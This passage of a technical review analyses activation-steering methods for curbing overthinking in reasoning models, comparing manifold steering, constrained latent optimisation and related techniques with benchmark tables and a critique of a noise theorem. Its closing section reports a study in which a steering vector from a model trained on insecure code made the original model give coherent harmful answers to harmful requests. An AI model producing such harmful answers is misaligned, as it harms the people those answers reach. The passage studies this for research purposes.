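This kind of error could affect manifold steering because the redundant and concise examples also differ in difficulty and position, and PCA on a pooled sample may keep those differences. The planted test didn't include projection onto ordinary principal components, so it doesn't show how well manifold steering would have done.

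The main experiments do include a baseline based on the top principal components of the target class. These are the results for Gemma-2-9b-it, with AxBench scored out of 2 and the other benchmarks out of 100:

| Steering vector | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| difference-in-means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| principal components | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
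| contrastive, k = 32 and w = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| contrastive, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Principal components improved on difference-in-means in two columns and did worse in the other two. On a Llama and a Qwen model of similar size, they did better on both personality and emotion, by 1 to 6 points. Choosing directions by variance can therefore help, but choosing them contrastively usually gained much more. Part of the contrastive method's lead comes from tuning k and w for each concept. With fixed values, it fell slightly behind difference-in-means on personality.

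Each method ran at its own best strength, which avoids the problem of comparing vectors at the same α. AxBench scores include fluency, and the personality and emotion scores count only settings that pass a threshold for fluency and relevance to the prompt. When that threshold rose from 85 to 90, the contrastive method's average gain on personality over the unsteered models dropped from 29% to 17%, just below the 18% for difference-in-means, so its advantage there depended on counting slightly worse text. On AxBench, the scores of 23 human raters put five methods, including the unsteered model, in the same order as the automatic judge, with the contrastive method first.

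None of these experiments involved long reasoning. Qwen3-8B can reason before it answers, but its reasoning mode was off. Applying the method to overthinking would require choosing competing classes, such as careful reasoning about hard problems, so that the projection could separate useless checks from useful ones.

The closest thing to a test of collapse is a set of 20-turn conversations with the same Qwen model. With difference-in-means, only 65% of replies were at least moderately fluent at the start and 13% at the end, as the model fell into repetition. With the contrastive vector, 98% were fluent by this measure at the start and 83% at the end, and nearly all expressed the target concept throughout. With principal components, every reply was at least moderately fluent, but only 9% expressed the concept at the start and 4% at the end. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' claim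 that text stays intact when steering is confined to the directions of greatest variance. But the vector also had almost no effect on the behaviour, and a vector with so little effect would leave the text intact whatever its direction.

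## The case for correcting only states that stray

Even a carefully cleaned steering vector applies a fixed push, which also moves activations from steps that were already concise and useful. Directional ablation adjusts the size of its change to each activation, but it also acts on both good and bad reasoning. On this view, strong steering fails because it moves states (activations at single points in a response) that were fine. That would explain why manifold steering still lowered accuracy at high strength, even though it removes the off-manifold component.

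The alternative is to find the region where the states of good reasoning lie, leave states inside it alone, and move the others only as far as its edge. Hou, Li and You tried this for overthinking in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*.

### A region around concise reasoning

Hou and colleagues first define a reasoning step's progress as both the change in the probability that the model will reach the right answer and the number of tokens by which the step shortens the expected response. Neither value is negative for a useful step. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of success and the expected remaining length is 1,000 tokens. After a step of 100 tokens, the chance is 70% and the expected remaining length is 700 tokens. The step's progress is then +0.1 in accuracy and 1,000 − 700 − 100 = +200 in length.

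Measuring progress requires many continuations from every step. Hou and colleagues used ten in their examples, which is too few to detect small changes, since a success rate from ten samples has a standard deviation of up to 16 percentage points. For the method itself, they used a proxy that needs less compute. They gave the model 300 questions from the MATH dataset along with the correct answers, and asked for compact derivations. They discarded the think block and placed the solution that followed it after the ordinary prompt, as if it were the model's reasoning. They then recorded the activation at each double line break, where one step ends and the next begins. They did the same with the model's ordinary reasoning on the same questions.

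PCA reduced these activations to 10–16 dimensions, depending on the model. In this space the concise steps formed a compact cluster, with the ordinary steps scattered around it. To enclose the cluster, Hou and colleagues sorted the ordinary steps into eight groups by position. For each group they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two sets of points, to separate that group from the concise steps. They then shifted each boundary so that at least 90% of the concise steps, and also their mean, were on the allowed side. With z for the coordinates of a state in the reduced space, the region is

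H = {z : wₘᵀz + bₘ ≤ 0 for m = 1, …, 8}.

Such a region is a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in more dimensions. Although each boundary keeps 90% of the concise steps, the whole region can contain far fewer. If each of the eight boundaries excluded a different tenth of the steps, together they would exclude 80%.

States outside the region are associated with worse reasoning. In R1-1.5B's ordinary responses, average distance from the region had a rank correlation of 0.50 with response length, and wrong answers tended to come from responses further from the region. Straying could explain this pattern by causing overthinking, but so could hard questions, which lead to both longer responses and more errors.

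It is also unclear what the region represents. The concise examples come from a model writing up a solution when it already had the answer. Moving a state towards them might make the model reason more efficiently, or it might make the model write as though it had already solved the problem. The difference matters mainly on hard problems, where a model that starts writing up too early could miss the idea it needs.

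### Moving a state to the nearest allowed point

While the model writes, the method checks the state at each double line break, at one layer. It reads off the coordinates z = Uᵀh, where the columns of U are the principal components, and looks for the nearest point of the region:

z* = the u in H that minimises ½‖z − u‖².

This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic quantity to minimise and linear constraints to respect. The correction is then

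h' = h + λU(z* − z),

with λ = 1 by default. If z is already in the region, z* equals z and nothing changes.

With a single constraint and a w of length 1, the answer is simple:

z* = z − max(0, wᵀz + b) w.

For example, take two dimensions with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −5, so that a state is allowed if 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ is at most 5. The state (3, 2) scores 3.4 and stays where it is. The state (7, 6) scores 9, which is 4 too many, so it moves 4 units back along w to (4.6, 2.8). Fixed steering along w treats the same two states quite differently:

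| Intervention | Result for (3, 2) | Result for (7, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| constrained optimisation, λ = 1 | (3, 2) | (4.6, 2.8) |
| adding −4w | (0.6, −1.2) | (4.6, 2.8) |
| ablating w, α = 1 | (0.96, −0.72) | (1.6, −1.2) |

Adding −4w is exactly the right correction for the state that strayed, but it also moves the other state by 4 units. Ablation reduces both scores to 0, although any score up to 5 was acceptable.

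The strength λ multiplies the state's distance from the boundary. At λ = 0.5, the state (7, 6) moves halfway to the boundary, and at λ = 1 it reaches it. At λ = 2 it ends up at (2.2, −0.4), as far inside the boundary as it was outside. This makes λ = 1 a natural stopping point, which a fixed push doesn't have.

When a state violates several constraints, the nearest point may lie on an edge or a corner of the polytope, and the simple formula no longer works. Hou and colleagues therefore divide the space into zones in advance, each with its own linear formula for z*. Finding the zone and applying the formula takes 0.3–0.5 milliseconds. With this shortcut, the time per response on MATH500 fell by 25–38%, roughly in proportion to the drop in the number of tokens.

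### Editing the push or editing the state

Manifold steering projects the steering vector once, before the model starts generating text. Hou and colleagues use no steering vector and project the state itself, so the direction and size of the correction can differ from step to step.

They also treat the part outside the principal subspace in the opposite way, leaving it unchanged. If the state in the example had a third coordinate of 9 outside the subspace, it would move from (7, 6, 9) to (4.6, 2.8, 9). Rebuilding the activation from z* alone would give (4.6, 2.8, 0), and Hou and colleagues warn that this could destroy details of the problem that the model needs. They didn't test a version that leaves this part out, so the benefit of keeping it is a plausible assumption.

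This is consistent with the interference account. A state may hold useful information outside the principal subspace even if the part of a steering vector that lies there is sampling noise. If it does, an arbitrary change there would be more likely to do harm.

Both methods steer only within the principal subspace. Constrained optimisation does so because its correction, λU(z* − z), is a combination of the columns of U. Good results for constrained optimisation therefore can't show that pushes outside the subspace are harmless, but they can show that adapting the correction to the state helps, if the method is compared with a fixed push in the same places.

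### Results on reasoning models

Hou and colleagues tested four models with their reasoning switched on: R1-1.5B, R1-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. Over six benchmarks the average response became 11.8–52.8% shorter, and accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. These are the results on four of the benchmarks, with accuracy and average tokens per response:

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
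|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | unsteered | 81.5% / 1,489 | 82.1% / 4,476 | 17.3% / 11,811 | 33.3% / 8,241 |
| | SEAL | 82.2% / 924 | 82.4% / 3,460 | 23.5% / 9,904 | 33.8% / 6,620 |
| | constrained | 83.1% / 853 | 83.2% / 2,949 | 26.7% / 8,502 | 36.4% / 5,651 |
| R1-7B | unsteered | 90.9% / 1,129 | 91.6% / 3,647 | 26.9% / 11,209 | 48.9% / 7,194 |
| | SEAL | 91.0% / 825 | 90.6% / 2,838 | 32.1% / 9,422 | 50.5% / 5,456 |
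| | constrained | 91.3% / 716 | 92.2% / 2,599 | 39.0% / 9,042 | 51.0% / 4,599 |
| Qwen3-4B | unsteered | 94.9% / 2,476 | 95.2% / 4,587 | 60.2% / 16,835 | 53.2% / 8,080 |
| | SEAL | 95.0% / 1,275 | 94.6% / 4,015 | 64.4% / 14,944 | 50.0% / 6,739 |
| | constrained | 95.4% / 1,168 | 95.8% / 3,550 | 67.1% / 14,809 | 57.5% / 6,698 |
| Qwen3-14B | unsteered | 95.6% / 1,433 | 96.2% / 4,559 | 67.1% / 16,019 | 63.6% / 7,323 |
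| | SEAL | 93.6% / 1,181 | 95.4% / 3,788 | 61.7% / 14,714 | 62.9% / 6,421 |
| | constrained | 96.4% / 1,011 | 96.8% / 3,510 | 70.4% / 13,144 | 64.1% / 6,309 |

The largest gain was 12.1 points, for R1-7B on AIME 2025. With 16 responses per problem, this is far too large to be sampling noise. Some of it may come from the 16,384-token cap, as with R1-8B's gain on AIME 2024. For R1-1.5B, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 40.0% with and without steering. Steering made that model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, but did not help it solve new ones.

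SEAL is the most informative comparison because, like constrained optimisation, it acts only at double line breaks and, in both R1 models, at layer 20. SEAL differs mainly in adding the same vector every time. Constrained optimisation was more accurate than SEAL in all 24 combinations and used fewer tokens in 23. This is good evidence that adding a fixed vector is the problem, but the tuning was uneven. Hou and colleagues used MATH500 to choose the layer and number of dimensions for constrained optimisation in each model, but ran SEAL with its default settings. The two methods also learned from different examples.

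Another baseline, ReBalance, steers with a vector but varies its strength according to the model's confidence. It was more accurate than constrained optimisation in three of the 24 combinations, but used more tokens in all 24.

Raising λ to 1 shortened responses without lowering accuracy. Raising it further saved few additional tokens and began to lower accuracy, though only slightly in R1-1.5B at strengths up to 1.6. The boundary therefore seems to be in about the right place, but its exact position isn't critical. Responses got shorter when anywhere from 20% to 100% of the concise steps fell inside each boundary, although a tight boundary lowered accuracy a little and the loosest one saved fewer tokens.

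A region built from one dataset also works on another. With a region built from GSM8K, R1-1.5B got almost the same result on MATH500 as with the default region, at 82.3% accuracy and 2,980 tokens. The main text says the default region came from a sample of the MATH training set, but one appendix labels it as coming from MATH500, which would mean that some test questions helped to build it. The GSM8K result shows that such an overlap can't explain much of the default region's performance.

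### Comparisons with manifold steering

Hou and colleagues cite manifold steering but did not run it. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, also cites it and ran SEAL in its place, as the published method most similar to it. That leaves an indirect comparison, through the SEAL results that both Huang and colleagues and Hou and colleagues report for the same models. The table gives the share of tokens that each method saved, calculated from their average lengths:

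| Model and benchmark | Manifold steering | SEAL, same experiment | Constrained optimisation | SEAL, same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, GSM8K | 71% | 47% | 43% | 38% |
| R1-1.5B, MATH500 | 27% | 22% | 34% | 23% |
| R1-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 12% | 9% | 37% | 30% |
| R1-7B, GSM8K | 62% | 27% | 37% | 27% |
| R1-7B, MATH500 | 41% | 31% | 29% | 22% |
| R1-7B, AMC 2023 | 24% | 19% | 30% | 18% |

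Both methods saved more than SEAL in every row. Manifold steering saved more on the easiest benchmark, and constrained optimisation saved more on the hardest. This could mean that a fixed push works best where most of the reasoning is redundant, but it could also reflect differences between the experiments. SEAL saved 9% on AMC 2023 with R1-1.5B in one experiment and 30% in the other, so the set-up alone can produce a gap of 20 points or more. Ranking the two methods would require a test with the same prompts, sampling and tuning.

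### Thresholds, gradients and limits on strength

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, also intervene only when a state strays, but they want to correct mistakes, not shorten the reasoning. They work with attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention part, and correct a head's output a before the layer adds it to the residual stream. For each training problem they sampled correct and incorrect solutions and subtracted the head's average output on the correct ones from its average on the incorrect ones. The few directions that best capture these differences across problems form the rows of a matrix B and span what they treat as an error subspace. With μ for the head's average output on correct solutions, the error score at each token is ‖B(a − μ)‖². If it exceeds a threshold, the method replaces a with

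a − αBᵀB(a − μ).

At α = 1 this resets the error part to its average on correct solutions and leaves everything else in the head's output unchanged.

The threshold is a high percentile of the scores on correct solutions, so the correction would still trigger at some tokens in those solutions. At the 95th percentile, for example, it would trigger at 5% of them.

Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 47.8% to 53.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 61.4% to 64.8% in Gemma-4-E4b-it. Both models also gained about 4 points on the programming problems of HumanEval. Li and colleagues did not run these instruction-tuned models as long-chain reasoning models. Their third model, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model, but they tested it only on generating molecules. The share of valid molecules rose from 50.4% to 54.8%, while a fixed method, inference-time intervention, reached 57.8% but with weaker binding to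 the target protein.

Li and colleagues also report that their method is less sensitive to steering strength. In Llama on MATH500, its accuracy stayed between 49.2% and 53.0% across the settings they tried, while inference-time intervention ranged from 21.4% to 49.8%. But the comparison is uneven, because their method steered one or three heads with α no higher than 1, while inference-time intervention steered 24 to 96 heads with α as high as 5. At α of 1 or less, inference-time intervention also varied little, from 47.2% to 49.8%. Their method reached 53.0% only at α = 1. Every weaker setting gave between 49.2% and 50.2%, no better than the best fixed method at 50.6%. Since they compared these settings on the test problems themselves, the true advantage is probably smaller than 5 points.

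Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026), in *GeoSteer*, let the direction of the push depend on the state. They had a larger model write good and flawed solutions to GSM8K problems and score each partial solution. They then trained two networks on the steered model's activations. A variational autoencoder compresses an activation h to a short code z, and a second network R predicts the quality score from z. The gradient g of R with respect to h shows which small change to the activation would raise the predicted score fastest, and the update is

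h' = h + βg/‖g‖.

Dividing by ‖g‖ moves every state a distance of β, however high its predicted score already is. The method therefore adapts the direction but has no stopping point. The results vary accordingly. At β = 150, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.3% to 84.9% in Qwen3-1.7B. At β = 300, it fell from 60.0% to 28.7% in Qwen3-0.6B, and Qwen3-4B did not improve at any strength. Kazama and colleagues report an average gain of 0.9 points, which appears to use the best strength for each model, chosen after the fact. Qwen3 models can write long chains of thought, but these tests used grade-school problems with four worked examples in the prompt. They measured accuracy and a judge's preference between solutions, which provide little evidence about overthinking or collapse.

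A third option is to keep the fixed vector and limit its strength by its effect on the output. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* does this with a bound on the KL divergence from the unsteered next-token probabilities. By the same approximation as for the sharp directions, a small push αv produces a divergence of about ½α²vᵀFv, so a limit of ε gives

α ≤ √(2ε / (vᵀFv)).

For example, if α = 1 produces a divergence of 0.08 nats and the limit is 0.02, the largest allowed strength is 0.5. This makes strengths comparable between vectors. However, when a small part of the vector causes most of the divergence, this method still shrinks the whole vector, whereas sharp removal would take out only that part. The formula also relies on the push being small, but a limit is most needed when steering is strong. Whether it protects good states depends on how it is applied. A limit calculated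 once from average activations still applies the same push everywhere, while one recalculated for each state would weaken the push where the model is most sensitive.

### If the region is curved

A polytope contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points, so if good states lay around a ring, a polytope that enclosed them would include the empty centre, as a flat principal subspace does. *Curveball Steering* follows bent paths instead. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which looks for components among products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves, so a straight step between components becomes a curve in the activation space. Like constrained optimisation, it adds back whatever part of the activation its components miss. It did better than linear steering on two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, but it has no results for long reasoning. The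 evidence that activations are curved is also weaker than it seems. *Curveball Steering* compares distances along a learned surface, measured in the activation space, with straight-line distances in the surface's own coordinates. It treats any ratio other than 1 as distortion, but a perfectly flat surface would have a ratio of 10 if its coordinates were ten times too small. In synthetic data with known curvature, bent paths had a clear advantage only when the curvature was high. Whether a flat projection is good enough for overthinking could therefore depend on how much reasoning states curve over the distance that steering moves them.

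### Can the state show which checks to keep?

Correcting only the states that stray assumes that a state contains enough information to tell useful reasoning from useless reasoning. Vitenko tested this with a fixed push and a gate that determines when to apply it.

To create the steering vector, Vitenko trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild an activation from such a description. He edited the descriptions at 35 points in a single response where Qwen3-1.7B was about to question its work, so that they predicted an ordinary next step instead. He then rebuilt each activation twice, once from the original description and once from the edited one, and averaged the differences into one direction. The method adds this direction at paragraph breaks in the think block, scaled to the activation's length.

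On all of GSM8K, this cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On MATH500, it cut token use by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. The loss in accuracy grew with difficulty, from nothing at level 1 to 8.2 points at level 5. On 128 competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points. A fixed push that removes necessary checks along with useless ones would produce this pattern, though Vitenko notes that other effects of steering could too.

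As a control, he added three random directions of the same length in the same places. On MATH500, these made responses 5–8% longer and changed accuracy by at most 0.35 points. A random direction in this model's 2,048 dimensions has on average only 0.5% of its squared length inside any ten-dimensional subspace, so these very large pushes were almost entirely outside the principal subspace. They did no visible damage when applied at one layer and only at paragraph breaks, which are about 3–5% of tokens. This suggests that how often one steers matters a great deal, and that SEAL and constrained optimisation may succeed partly because they leave most tokens unsteered.

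To find out which checks were useful, Vitenko stopped the model before and after each one and forced it to answer. Of 43,539 checks, 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 41% left a right answer unchanged. In most of the others, the answer was wrong both before and after. A direction built only from the checks that changed nothing was nearly identical to one built only from the useful checks, with a cosine of at least 0.98. Steering with it saved as many tokens as steering with the original direction and lost about as much accuracy. Choosing better examples therefore did not make the steering selective.

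The activations did contain some information about which checks would help. A simple classifier predicted with an AUC of 0.84 (the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) whether a useful check was about to start. Whenever one seemed likely, Vitenko switched steering off at that paragraph break and the next three. As a control, he switched it off at the same share of breaks, chosen at random. On 400 hard MATH problems, using the classifier saved 20.1% of tokens with an accuracy of 86.75%, while the random control saved 29.5% with an accuracy of 87.75%. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but using the classifier clearly saved fewer tokens, and there is no sign that it protected accuracy.

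The gate failed mainly because only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks come right before a useful check. On responses that Vitenko had not used for training, the gate opened at 10% of the breaks and caught 37% of the useful checks, so about one opening in 50 came right before a useful check. In the steered responses, the gate preserved twice as many useful checks as random skipping did, but also 2.6 times as many useless ones.

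Constrained optimisation avoids part of this difficulty because it reacts to where the state is and doesn't try to predict which checks will help. When the state is only slightly outside the region, the correction is small. But the region comes from concise solutions that contain hardly any checks, so the method has no obvious way to recognise a useful one. In R1-1.5B on MATH500, it cut the number of checking words per response from 28.5 to 6.0. Its accuracy gains on AIME 2025 are hard to reconcile with the losses that Vitenko found on competition problems for every method he tried, including SEAL. In Hou and colleagues' tests, SEAL gained 4.2 points on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-4B and lost 5.4 with Qwen3-14B, so results on these problems seem to depend heavily on the model and the set-up. Running constrained optimisation on Vitenko's problems and counting the useful checks that survive would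 show whether it is more selective or just makes smaller changes.

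## Is the discarded component noise?

Manifold steering deletes the part of the steering vector outside the principal subspace because Huang and colleagues regard it as estimation noise. They support this with Theorem 4.1, which gives the expected squared length of the discarded component:

E‖r_other‖² = tr((I − P)Σ_noise), with Σ_noise = C/n₁ + C/n₂.

Here C is the covariance of the activations, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of redundant and concise examples, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor I − P limits the sum to variance outside the principal subspace. In the theorem, r is the difference between the two averages before rescaling to length 1.

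### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that each set of activations follows a normal distribution with its own mean and the same covariance C. By a standard result, an average of n independent activations then has covariance C/n, and the difference between two such averages has covariance C/n₁ + C/n₂. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a similar result when one set is fixed and the other is a random sample of N examples with covariance Σ. The total variance of the difference is then tr(Σ)/N.

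The mistake comes next. The proof sets E[rrᵀ] equal to this covariance, which is correct only if r averages to zero. But r averages to δ, the true difference between the two means, so

E[rrᵀ] = δδᵀ + Σ_noise,

and therefore

E‖r_other‖² = ‖(I − P)δ‖² + tr((I − P)Σ_noise).

Suppose the subspace is the first of two axes, δ is (3, 1), and the variance along the second axis is 1. With 100 examples per set, the theorem gives 0.02 for the expected squared length outside the subspace. The correct value is 1.02, nearly all of which comes from a real difference between the sets.

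The theorem's formula still holds if δ lies entirely inside the subspace, and Huang and colleagues assume that the direction for overthinking lies there. But then the theorem can't be evidence that the discarded component is noise, because it assumes that the component contains nothing else. The expected length of zero after projection isn't evidence either, because projection removes everything outside the subspace, whether it is noise or not.

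### How much noise projection removes

Huang and colleagues published enough figures to estimate the size of the sampling term, though they don't calculate it. They computed r from 100 examples per set, so Σ_noise is C/100 + C/100 = 0.02C, ignoring the outliers they dropped. If V is the total variance of the activations, the total noise is 0.02V. Ten components explain about 70% of the variance, and the noise splits in the same proportions, so about 0.014V lies inside the principal subspace and 0.006V outside. Projection removes only the part outside, which is about 30% of the noise.

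The noise in an average is strongest in the directions where the activations vary most, which are the principal components. Each of the subspace's ten directions has about 800 times as much noise as a typical direction outside it. Projection therefore removes much less of the noise than the 99.7% it would remove if the noise were equally strong in all of the roughly 3,600 dimensions.

If C comes from a pooled sample, the split is slightly more favourable to projection, because some of the pooled variance comes from the difference between the sets and not from sampling noise. For example, if ‖δ‖² = V and δ lies inside the subspace, this difference accounts for 0.25V of the variance there. The noise is then 0.009V inside the subspace and 0.006V outside it, so projection removes 40% of the noise.

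Using more examples would reduce noise more than projection does. With 500 examples per set and no projection, the total noise would be 0.004V, compared with 0.014V after projecting a vector computed from 100 per set. On these numbers, projection reduces noise about as much as going from 100 examples per set to 143. Huang and colleagues already had 500 of each, which they used for PCA. If sampling noise causes the rebound, computing r from all of them should delay or weaken the rebound without any projection.

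*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) comes closest to this experiment. It varied the number of contrasting examples behind each steering vector and tested coefficients from 1 to 10. With few examples, expression of the target trait peaked at a low coefficient. With more examples, expression kept rising, and text quality collapsed only at higher coefficients. This is the best evidence that sampling noise contributes to collapse.

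However, the raw difference between the positive and negative activations also shrank as the number of examples grew. One would expect this, because the vector's squared length is on average ‖δ‖² plus the noise. If ‖δ‖² is 0.1V, the expected squared length is 0.3V with 10 examples per set and 0.11V with 200. The 10-example vector is then about 1.65 times as long, so it pushes activations as far at a coefficient of 5 as the 200-example vector does at 8.3. Unless the vectors had the same length, collapse would come at a higher coefficient with more data even if the noise did no particular harm.

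The sampling term also limits how much of r could be noise that projection removes. If the two sets had the same true mean, r would be pure noise, and on average only about 30% of its squared length would lie outside the subspace. A real difference inside the subspace would lower this share. If the discarded component made up, say, 60% of the squared length of r, most of that component would probably be a real difference between the sets. Huang and colleagues could easily check the share, but they don't report it for any model.

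### How much of the true difference projection can remove

If the PCA sample pools two sets of equal size, as Huang and colleagues describe in the text of their paper, projection can remove only a limited amount of δ. They don't derive this limit, but it follows from the definition of PCA.

The pooled covariance is again C = C_within + ¼δδᵀ. Let u be the unit vector that points along (I − P)δ. The variance along u is

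uᵀCu = uᵀC_within u + ¼(uᵀδ)² ≥ ¼‖(I − P)δ‖²,

because the first term can't be negative and uᵀδ is the length of (I − P)δ. But u is perpendicular to the top k components, and no such direction has a variance above the next eigenvalue, λₖ₊₁. It follows that

‖(I − P)δ‖² ≤ 4λₖ₊₁.

A large difference between the sets creates so much variance that the top principal components include most of it. If the eleventh eigenvalue is 1% of ‖δ‖², projection with k = 10 removes at most 4% of ‖δ‖². The cosine between δ and its projection is then at least √0.96, or about 0.98.

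The guarantee is weaker when the sets are closer together. These figures all use λ₁₁ = 0.01V:

| Squared length of δ | Largest share of δ that projection can remove | Lowest possible cosine | Noise removed, relative to δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 4% | 0.98 | 0.6% |
| 0.25V | 16% | 0.92 | 2.4% |
| 0.1V | 40% | 0.77 | 6% |
| 0.04V | 100% | 0 | 15% |

The shares refer to squared length. In every row, projection could remove up to 0.04V of the true difference along with 0.006V of noise, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

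Huang and colleagues don't report ‖δ‖ or λ₁₁. If ten components explain exactly 70% of the variance, λ₁₁ can't be larger than the average variance they each explain, 0.07V. With ‖δ‖² = V, this gives a cosine of at least 0.85. The true λ₁₁ is probably smaller, since the first few components usually explain much more variance than the tenth.

The limit doesn't apply if the PCA used only redundant examples, as the caption of the variance plot suggests, because δ then adds nothing to the covariance and projection could remove all of δ. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows on real datasets that the direction of greatest variance may not be the shift between positive and negative examples. This can happen even with a pooled sample, because with k = 1 the limit is 4λ₂, which may be larger than ‖δ‖².

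The limit is somewhat at odds with the benefits that Huang and colleagues report. In the first row of the table, noise and true difference together put at most about 4.5% of the squared length of r outside the subspace, so projection would turn r by at most about 12 degrees. Such a small change could still matter if the discarded part were unusually harmful, like the sharp directions that Azizi and colleagues removed. If projection changes r a lot, either the sets are not so well separated or the PCA sample was not an equal pool, and the discarded component may include much of the true difference.

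### The two sets differ in more than overthinking

δ is the difference between two particular sets of activations that differ in more than overthinking, so keeping δ isn't necessarily a success, although we have counted it as one so far.

One set of activations comes from the word "wait", partway through a very long response, and the other from the end of the prompt. The vector can therefore encode the current token, its position in the text, and whether the preceding text includes the model's own reasoning.

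These differences are part of δ, so they don't average out with more examples. Projection doesn't reliably remove them either, because the limit on the loss of δ applies to any large difference between the sets. A large difference in position is therefore as likely to survive as a large difference in behaviour. In the planted test from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, a skewed choice of topics was enough to turn an ordinary steering vector largely towards the topic.

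Huang and colleagues found no significant differences in activation patterns between hesitation words, and settled on "wait". The vector therefore probably doesn't depend on that particular word. But the words they compared were all hesitation words in the middle of a response, so the check doesn't show how much of the vector comes from comparing the middle of a response with the end of a prompt.

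Their plot of the two sets is also hard to interpret. The residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token, which is the same for every example in one set and different in the other, so the sets should be easiest to tell apart at the start. In the plot for R1-7B, however, they overlap considerably in the early layers and separate in the later ones. This seems to suggest that the separation reflects something more abstract than the token, but the plot probably doesn't show all the directions in which the sets differ.

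There is good evidence that the vector includes something related to overthinking. Steering with it shortens responses, and in one example from Huang and colleagues, reversing it made the model hesitate and repeatedly recheck its work. But the vector could still contain much else.

SEAL avoids part of the problem by taking activations for both of its groups at double line breaks, but its vector still contains information about the question. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that removing this information weakens the vector if the behaviour overlaps with the directions they remove. Manifold steering can also weaken the vector, if part of the behaviour lies outside the directions it keeps.

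A better-matched contrast would compare "wait" before a redundant check with "wait" before a useful one, at about the same point in the response. The difference may be small, because Vitenko's directions from useless and useful checks were nearly identical. An overthinking vector may therefore mostly represent checking in general.

### How much depends on where one reads the activations

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested how much the choice of text and token affects a steering vector. They steered three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. Each vector came from 16 source prompts. They kept the additive intervention the same and changed only which text the activations came from and which tokens they used. An output counted as a success only if it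 showed the target and remained readable, so repetitive text counted as a failure. These are the average success rates across the three models:

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source contained no examples of the behaviour, while the worst consisted entirely of them. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is strongest at an execution boundary, where the model is about to begin or continue the behaviour. Each rate uses the layers and strength that worked best for that source on the test questions. When they chose these settings on separate questions instead, reading the last token of the instruction and question still beat averaging over the answer by 20 to 29 percentage points.

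By this account, "wait" is a sensible place to look for a signal related to checking, because the model is often about to check something there. The end of the prompt is also an execution boundary, but there the model is about to start reasoning. Subtracting one from the other keeps whatever is specific to each place.

That can be a large part of the activation. Ye and colleagues took prompts that led up to a target behaviour and removed the instruction and the worked examples, leaving the same final question and the same opening words of the answer. The activation at the last token changed surprisingly little in two of the models, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 between the two versions in Qwen and 0.77 in Gemma. In Llama it was 0.55. They then subtracted the activation on the shortened prompt from the one on the full prompt, a method they call tail subtraction. The table shows success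 rates for vectors built from averages:

| Steering vector | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| target activations alone | 28.8% | 16.8% | 40.6% |
| minus ordinary contrasting examples | 60.1% | 34.8% | 58.4% |
| minus matched shortened prompts | 86.3% | 54.6% | 72.5% |

The matched contrast gained 14 to 26 points over ordinary contrasting examples without projection. The most likely reason is that matching cancels context that ordinary contrasts leave in the vector. But it also reduces sampling noise, because the variation between questions cancels within each pair, and this could make a real difference with only 16 prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of leftover context from that of sampling noise. It also didn't include long reasoning or directional ablation.

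### What a low-rank vector can lose

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, are among the few to vary the number of components systematically. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and the trained model on the same 6,000 prompts, and averaged the difference between their activations. Both models read the same tokens in the same positions, so position can't confound the comparison.

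Without steering, the original model gave no coherent harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. With the full vector, it gave them to 23.3% of the requests in the main experiment, and to 33.5% in a comparison of layers that used the same layers and strength. A vector from a model trained on secure code had no such effect. Cao and colleagues then built vectors from the top k principal components:

| k | Coherent harmful answers |
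|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 7.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% |
| 7 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 13.4% |
| 15 | 13.1% |

They take the plateau after k = 10 as a sign that the harmful direction is concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace. But the plateau reaches only 40% to 58% of the full vector's effect, depending on which result one uses for the full vector.

These vectors are not projections of the mean difference, so the missing effect doesn't directly measure what manifold steering would lose. Cao and colleagues subtracted the mean difference before running PCA, so the components describe how the effect of training varies between prompts. They then added the components, weighted by the variance each explains, and scaled the sum to the length of the original vector. Suppose the mean difference has coordinates (1, 4) along two components, and the first explains three times as much variance as the second.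 Projection would keep (1, 4), while weighting by variance gives a multiple of (3, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.54 with the projection.

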